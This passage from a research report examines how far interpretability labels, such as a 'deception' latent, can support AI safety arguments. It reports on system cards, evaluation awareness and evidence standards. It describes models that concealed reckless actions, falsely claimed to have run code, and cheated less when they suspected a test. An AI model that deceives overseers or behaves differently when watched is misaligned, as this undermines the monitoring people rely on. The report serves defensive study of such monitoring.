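A confidence interval doesn't correct for any of this, because it measures only the error from drawing a limited number of cases at random. If the example had 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, 400 of the 800 retested labels would survive. The 95% interval would shrink to about 47% to 53%, further from the true rate of 80%. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to draw published labels at random, retest them all by the same rules, and report every result.

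## Which safety arguments rely on labels, and what happens if a label is wrong?

The survival rate of labels matters little if researchers only use them to choose their next experiment, but much more if a developer uses one to decide whether a model is safe to release. The harm from a wrong label then depends on how the developer uses it in that decision.

### Three uses of a label

Suppose researchers label a latent "deception" because it tends to be active when a model misleads people. A developer could use the label in three ways:

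- Alarm: when the latent is active, someone investigates.
- Evidence of absence: the latent stayed silent during testing, so the model probably wasn't deceiving anyone.
- Intervention: the developer suppresses the latent to make the model more honest.

An alarm based on a component's activity can work even if the label is wrong about what the component computes and what its output does, as long as the activity predicts deception on the inputs the developer monitors. For example, the "cryptographic keys" latent in GPT-2 small could have flagged prompts on which the model was likely to fail, even though its label was probably wrong about why. People can also catch false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts. The bigger danger is that the alarm stops working on new kinds of input, as classifiers based on hallucination neurons did outside factual questions.

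A component's inactivity is evidence that there was no deception only if the component is active in nearly every case of deception. The share of such cases in which it is active is the label's precision, as defined earlier for written descriptions. The "starts with S" latent would fail this test because it doesn't activate on "short". The label's claim about range matters most here, since the developer wants to draw a conclusion about situations that nobody tested. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because nobody has a particular reason to examine a transcript in which the component was inactive.

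An intervention depends on the claim that changing a component reliably has the intended effect and does little other damage. The component doesn't have to be the one the model normally uses. For example, edits to randomly chosen attention heads often made a model as truthful as edits to heads chosen using probes did. But researchers who use an intervention to learn about the model's ordinary behaviour also need to know what they suppressed.

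### What silence is worth

An invented example shows how doubt about a label affects the first two uses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceiving its developer. Suppose also that a latent labelled "deception" is active during testing in 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive and 900 are honest. The latent stays silent in 10 of the deceptive models and 855 of the honest ones, so silence lowers the probability of deception to 10 / 865, or 1.2%. In general,

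P(deceptive | silent) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the initial probability of deception, r is the share of deceptive models in which the latent is active, and f is the rate of false alarms. If r is 50% instead of 90%, the probability after silence is 5.5%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the 90% label is wrong and the latent is active no more often in deceptive models than in honest ones. In that case, the latent will be inactive in 95 of the 100 deceptive models instead of 10. The expected number of deceptive models with an inactive latent is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 95 = 35.5, and the probability that a model with an inactive latent is deceptive is 35.5 / 890.5, or 4.0%.

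| Invented case | Probability of deception after silence | Probability of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Active in 90% of deceptive models | 1.2% | 67% |
| Active in 50% of deceptive models | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90%, but with a 30% chance that the label is wrong | 4.0% | 59% |

Accounting for doubt about the label more than triples the estimated risk when there is no alarm, but only lowers the probability after an alarm from 67% to 59%.

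More testing with the same latent doesn't remove this doubt. Suppose the developer runs a second, independent set of tests and the latent again doesn't activate. If the label is certain to be right, the probability that the model is deceptive falls from 1.2% to 0.12%. With the doubtful label, it falls only from 4.0% to 3.3%, and no number of further tests could bring it below 3.2%, because a latent unrelated to deception is no more likely to activate in a deceptive model than in an honest one. Better evidence for the label helps more, since cutting the chance that it is wrong from 30% to 5% lowers the probability after the first set of tests from 4.0% to 1.6%.

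The tally of retested labels can't provide a real figure to replace the 30%, because it includes few labels of this kind and no randomly sampled ones.

### Alarms in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In several recent cards, Anthropic interprets internal representations as signs of deception or of awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on such "white-box" analyses. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, says the team trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The labels on its latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the same card, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts using latents for concepts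 such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless actions and covered them up. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary, reports that latents associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. This supports using the latents as an alarm, because the model's actions independently pointed to concealment. It is much weaker evidence that the latents would be active during a deception nobody had noticed.

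By September, Anthropic was using a tool that doesn't need a fixed label for each latent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a natural language autoencoder that writes a description of the model's activation at one token. An AI investigator based on Claude then looked for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

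In one coding session, the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and reported that the second won decisively "in my runs". The session had no tools for running code, so the report was false. The autoencoder described the activations as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The lack of tools confirms that the result was fabricated, but not that the model was aware of it. The description might reflect the kind of text the model was writing rather than knowledge that influenced its answer. Anthropic didn't report changing the activations in this example to see whether the model would admit that it hadn't run anything.

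The other detailed example concerns awareness of being tested. Over many simulated months, the model talked to a user who had become heavily dependent on it, and it kept directing the user towards a therapist and other people. The conversation never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". The model's visible reasoning later briefly mentioned that the scenario might be a roleplay or a consistency test. This supports the description somewhat, although it came much later in the conversation.

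Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found raised significant concerns about misalignment. The analysis mostly covered transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so it can't show how common the patterns are or what the tool misses. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the descriptions might not fit the released version.

### Measuring the effect of test awareness

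Anthropic's November card covers the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the card measures the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice or action.

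Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The score includes a claim about how awareness affects behaviour, but it comes from a judge's reading of the evidence instead of an experiment that changes the awareness. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Without one, readers can't tell how much the audit's other results overstate the model's good behaviour.

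In February, Anthropic suppressed representations in Claude Opus 4.6 that its researchers had labelled as evaluation awareness, then repeated the behavioural audits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, with little effect elsewhere. Anthropic had reported a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

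Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, because it would have less reason to suspect a test. Or the model might recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use. In that case, suppressing the representations removes a useful safeguard, and the audit results may be sound. The intervention has an effect under both interpretations, but the conclusion about safety depends on what the representations do. The suppression also reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness, so it may have removed only part of what the label describes.

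Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about testing without relying on a label. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment built to tempt models into cheating. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which removing passages about being tested from a model's written reasoning increased covert behaviour, and inserting such passages reduced it. Both results are in the same direction as the Opus 4.6 result and make Anthropic's first interpretation more plausible, though they involve other models and different kinds of misbehaviour.

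An intervention can also reveal an effect that the label doesn't suggest. *Overview*, a summary of the whole card, reports that representations of positive emotions made Mythos Preview act more impulsively, while those of negative emotions made it more cautious. Someone who wanted a more cautious model and had only the labels might have strengthened the positive emotions.

### Where silence enters the safety argument

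Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the conclusion that most resembles an argument from absence. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that widely affects its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four supporting claims concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. White-box analyses are a small part of the alignment assessment, so a wrong label wouldn't invalidate the whole argument.

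Several lines of evidence help less if they can fail for the same reason. The report acknowledges that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, the behavioural tests would look too reassuring. Internal readouts could reveal this, unless their labels miss the same cases.

Anthropic has also changed its overall judgement for reasons unrelated to labels. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating for Mythos 5.2.

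### Should safety depend on interpretability?

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal of interpretability as an MRI for AI, precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings fully. He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on track to build one. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problem, and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. In a passage quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025), Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

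One piece of evidence for this view was an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The experiment shows that these tools can help people find a problem they know exists, but it doesn't show how much confidence developers should have in a model when a search finds nothing.

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubted in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research would produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but Nanda thought that rigorously proving that a model is not deceptive would be extremely hard, because they might have missed the deception. Nanda still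 favoured investing in interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

The two positions disagree mainly about how much the absence of an alarm proves. Nanda's objection also applies to behavioural tests, which can't prove a negative either and are less useful when a model recognises them. That is a good reason to want a second source of evidence from inside the model, even an unreliable one. In the invented example, the absence of an alarm from a doubtful label cut the probability of deception from 10% to 4.0%. That reduction is useful, but 4.0% is still far too high for anyone who needs near-certainty before trusting a very powerful system.

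Nanda later became more pessimistic. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Anthropic's current practice is also closer to a set of overlapping checks than to a decisive scan. The Opus 4.6 card describes interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior", and the September card uses them to examine how far to trust the behavioural results. Amodei's 2025 forecast was about a tool that didn't yet exist, so this practice doesn't refute it, but no card described here treats an inactive component as enough to clear a model for release.

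## What evidence should a label meet before a safety argument relies on it?

Developers already use labels as alarms and as targets for interventions, but researchers have not agreed on how good a label must be for either use. Some proposed standards specify what a paper must disclose, and others set tests that a label or method must pass.

### Stating the assumptions

An intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. In *Position*, the audit of causal claims mentioned earlier, Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching. The chosen components must include every pathway behind the behaviour, patching must not switch on a pathway that the model normally leaves unused, and the score must measure the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that any of these is true. Lin and Liu therefore ask each paper to:

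1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports the claim
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Under this norm, "Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that reported the indirect-object circuit, would have had to state and test the first two assumptions. The second failed when other researchers patched a trained direction in GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP. But the norm would probably have changed little, because the paper patched whole heads, which makes that failure less likely, and it had already tested completeness and reported the sets of heads that failed the test.

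The norm would have been more useful for sparse autoencoders. Treating latents as the model's own units of meaning assumes there is one correct set. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

In the first audit, one person coded ten papers. None had a section on assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

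Two people then coded 30 papers. Lin and Liu counted 19 that substituted a score for assumptions when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them against the papers. The coders agreed on this question for 77% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less often on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (57% of papers, with a kappa of 0.26).

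Lin and Liu are most confident in their finding that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions. However, the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have seen such a section. The evidence for this claim comes from the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu did not choose at random.

### Public review

A paper's disclosures help only if someone checks them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, then turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Each claim would link to the experiments, plots and other claims it depends on. If any of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert people who follow that claim.

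Useful checks are currently easy to miss. For example, Lan and colleagues cite a forum comment by a researcher who ran causal scrubbing on the indirect-object circuit and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, less than expected from its faithfulness score. Two of the guidelines they suggest would also have caught errors described in this report. Measuring a latent's recall would have exposed the gap in the "starts with S" latent, and running a labelling method on a random network would have shown that it can produce good descriptions even when the network is untrained.

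They also describe an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors inspect the prompts and reproduce the main results, but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the central claim until the researchers repeat the study with a better metric.

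The platform is still only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users they have yet to recruit.

### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can pick one that their label meets. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation had to match the model's outputs and weights, and predict the effects of patching and of removing single components.

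The difference between the outputs was 1.74 times the limit, so the explanation failed the first test. It passed the other three, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed them. The explanation was an annotated copy of the trained model, so the weights matched automatically. Predicting the effects was also mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from small numerical errors. When McCann used one model to predict the effects in others that had started from different random weights, the correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the required 0.99. A preset threshold is therefore useful only if a wrong explanation could fail the test.

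*Explanation Multiplicity* applies a threshold to agreement between analysts. It searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The evidence is acceptable at a tolerance α only if

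share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings must give the same statement. The most common statement, a large circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the settings, and the next, a small circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. When the comparison covered only circuits of equal size and considered only their location, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

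A circuit that depends on one team's settings would fail this rule. The study covers only one model and one task, though, and its claims are much broader than a label for a particular head.

### Checking every step

A wrong explanation can still predict the right outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore compare an explanation with the network at each step. They need one translation from the network's activations into the explanation's concepts, and another from the concepts back into activations. A valid explanation must then satisfy four axioms on nearly all inputs:

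| | All steps so far | One step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | The explanation, run from the input, gives the same concepts as the network | Given the network's previous state, the explanation gives the right next state |
| Output | Replacing all these steps with the explanation leaves the answer unchanged | Replacing this step leaves the answer unchanged |

The first column matters because errors can add up across steps. If each of ten steps fails on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on up to 10% of them.

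Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and up to five variables. They found that 34 neurons in the second layer respond to particular assignments of true or false to the variables. They wrote two sets of labels for these neurons. In the simple set, each neuron is active if any of several assignments makes the formula true. The more complex set is based on decision trees.

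| Labels | Wrong about the neurons' activity | Changes the answer when it replaces the network's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% of inputs | 0.29% of inputs |
| Decision trees | 18.2% of inputs | 1.28% of inputs |

The simple labels described the neurons less accurately but preserved the answer better, so a researcher who tested only the output would have chosen them. The first two accounts of group composition posed a similar problem.

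The axioms leave room for judgement too. When Palumbo and colleagues checked the trigonometric account of the network that adds modulo 113, they found no mismatches, but they had to decide which differences between continuous values to ignore. For one step, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, that step failed the check on essentially every input.

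Hu and colleagues propose principles instead of numerical tests. They ask researchers to treat the choice of component as a hypothesis, check that the model uses the information found in that component, and establish the component's role. They then ask researchers to work out how the roles depend on one another and which parts of the account hold in other conditions or models. All these inferences depend on how the researchers measured the model.

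To establish a component's role, a researcher should predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, and what it will leave unchanged. The label "negative name mover" would have done badly by this standard, since it didn't predict how head 10.7 behaves without the name movers. Hu and colleagues support the principles with examples from neuroscience and interpretability, but don't test whether following them prevents mistakes.

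### Testing methods on known answers

Researchers can also test a method on models whose circuits they already know. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such transformers, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified indirect-object circuit. They assigned each step of the known algorithm to part of a new transformer, then trained the transformer to match the algorithm's result when they swapped activations in both. They also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

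One search method was clearly better than another on the benchmark's known circuits. The two had seemed about equally good in earlier tests, when researchers compared their results with circuits found by hand.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a private test set. One track scores methods for finding circuits. The other tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. Adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 + 47 does not. If a direction represents the carried digit, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

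A method trained for this purpose produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. Across the tasks in this track, sparse autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary neurons, so a label doesn't deserve extra confidence just because it describes a latent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later improvements on both tracks, some of them from combining several circuit searches.

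These benchmarks assess methods. A good score makes a method's next label more believable, but researchers still have to test that label.

### Objections and replies

Standards could create false confidence. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that passing should count as only one part of an evaluation. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write empty sections on assumptions, and want reviewers to distinguish these from real tests. McCann's three automatic passes suggest that the worry is justified. A better safeguard is to run each test on a label known to be wrong and discard the test if the label passes.

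Models with known circuits may also differ from ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are very small and do only one task each, but argue that if a method fails on them, it won't give faithful results in the largest models. Mueller and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this argument. On a model with a known indirect-object circuit, measuring every connection's effect by activation patching had an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method. Yet on GPT-2 small, the same method found circuits that matched the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Either the known-circuit model is unusual, or a circuit can match a model's behaviour while containing the wrong connections. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the method may have scored poorly because it was too slow to run on many examples.

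Strict tests take time, and researchers may avoid standards that slow them down. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements. Checking Palumbo and colleagues' axioms is easy once an explanation exists, but producing one detailed enough to check is much harder. It makes sense to require such a detailed explanation only when a safety argument depends on how the model computes something.

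The last objection to these requirements is that a partly wrong label can still be useful. If a label helps developers steer a model, they may not care whether it describes the mechanism correctly. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define what it means for the label to work and test whether it does under realistic conditions. The objection is a good reason to set different requirements for different uses, but not to drop them.

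### A graded standard

The standard below is a synthesis of these proposals, and none of the sources sets it out in this form.

| Use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Any use | The label states its claim, its range and the model version. Researchers disclose their assumptions, fix the pass mark in advance and report every result. |
| Alarm | The component predicts the behaviour on new inputs of the kinds the developer will monitor, with a tolerable rate of false alarms. |
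| Evidence of absence | Researchers have measured the component's recall on varied cases of the behaviour, which they confirmed without using the component. |
| Intervention | Changing the component has the intended effect, does so more than matched controls, and causes little other damage. |

A component used as an alarm should also outperform simpler methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. It asks whether methods that don't use interpretability could do the same safety tasks just as well. A latent that detects deception no better than a reader of the transcript adds little, unless it catches cases the reader misses.

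When a safety argument treats a component's inactivity as evidence that the model isn't being deceptive, the number of confirmed cases of deception limits how strong the claim can be. If the component's true miss rate is m, the chance that it is active in all n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. When no misses are observed, setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. A component that was active in all 30 of 30 cases could therefore still miss up to 9.5% of deceptions, and one that was active in all 300 of 300 could miss up to 1%. This assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the developer is worried about. Cases that researchers found because the component was active can't count, since they would make its recall look perfect.

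For interventions, Quirke adds two controls to the same-operation control described earlier. One copies an activation from a prompt with the same answer, and the other makes a random change of similar size. Quirke also requires the model's preferred answer to change, because a small shift in log-probability shows only that the component has some effect. Researchers should also repeat an ablation with a second kind of replacement value.

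### Applying it to hallucination neurons

The "hallucination neuron" label is a useful test because a developer could want it for all three purposes.

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear claim | The name suggests both that the neurons predict false answers and that they cause them | Not met until someone separates the two |
| Alarm: works on new inputs | Gao and colleagues' classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate on new trivia, but Vaddi and Vaddi's averaged an AUROC of only 0.563 across domains | Partly met, for factual questions |
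| Alarm: beats simpler methods | The classifiers beat ones that used random neurons | Not settled by that comparison |
| Absence: high recall on varied inputs | The accuracy figures imply many misses even on trivia | Not met |
| Intervention: fewer false answers | Changing the neurons' activity barely affected error rates in three models, and zeroing them slightly lowered accuracy in another | Not met |
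| Intervention: less compliance | Strengthening the neurons generally made models more compliant, but none of the later studies repeated the test | Unresolved |

The classifiers' recall depends on how their errors divide between true and false answers. If the errors divide equally, an accuracy of 70% to 84% means that the classifiers miss 16% to 30% of the false answers. Half the trivia answers in that test were false, so an unflagged answer would be false 16% to 30% of the time. In very different domains, a missing flag gives a developer almost no evidence that an answer is true.

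A developer could reasonably use these neurons to choose which factual answers to recheck, after comparing the neurons with a simpler method such as prompting the model for a confidence estimate. The evidence doesn't support treating unflagged answers as true, or suppressing the neurons to make a model more accurate.

### What is possible in the largest models

Developers can already meet the requirements for disclosure and preset thresholds, which don't depend on a model's size. They can also test alarms, which mainly requires running the model on new inputs and recording its activations. Anthropic has suppressed representations in its largest models, so it could run matched controls, such as suppressing random directions of similar size.

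Complete explanations are much further off. Mueller and colleagues found that exact activation patching takes too long as models grow, and the largest language model they ran it on had 0.5 billion parameters. Faster methods estimate the effects but can be inaccurate. In Pythia-70M, McCann found that a common estimate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects of removing layers. A slower estimate reached 0.98, but McCann has not tested either on models with 10 billion parameters or more. Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms only on very small transformers.

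Outside checks depend on access. Another paper titled *Position*, on behavioural testing and governance, argues that test results alone can't support claims that a dangerous property is absent. It considers it feasible now, if laboratories cooperate, to gather narrow mechanistic evidence about particular claims, and suggests a pilot of two to three years. It is still unclear whether regulators could reproduce such evidence using legal powers of access.

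Recall is the hardest requirement to meet for a label such as "deception". Developers can measure it on models they have trained or instructed to deceive, and on deceptions that other monitoring has caught. They have no confirmed examples of deceptions that every method has missed, and more computing power would not provide any.
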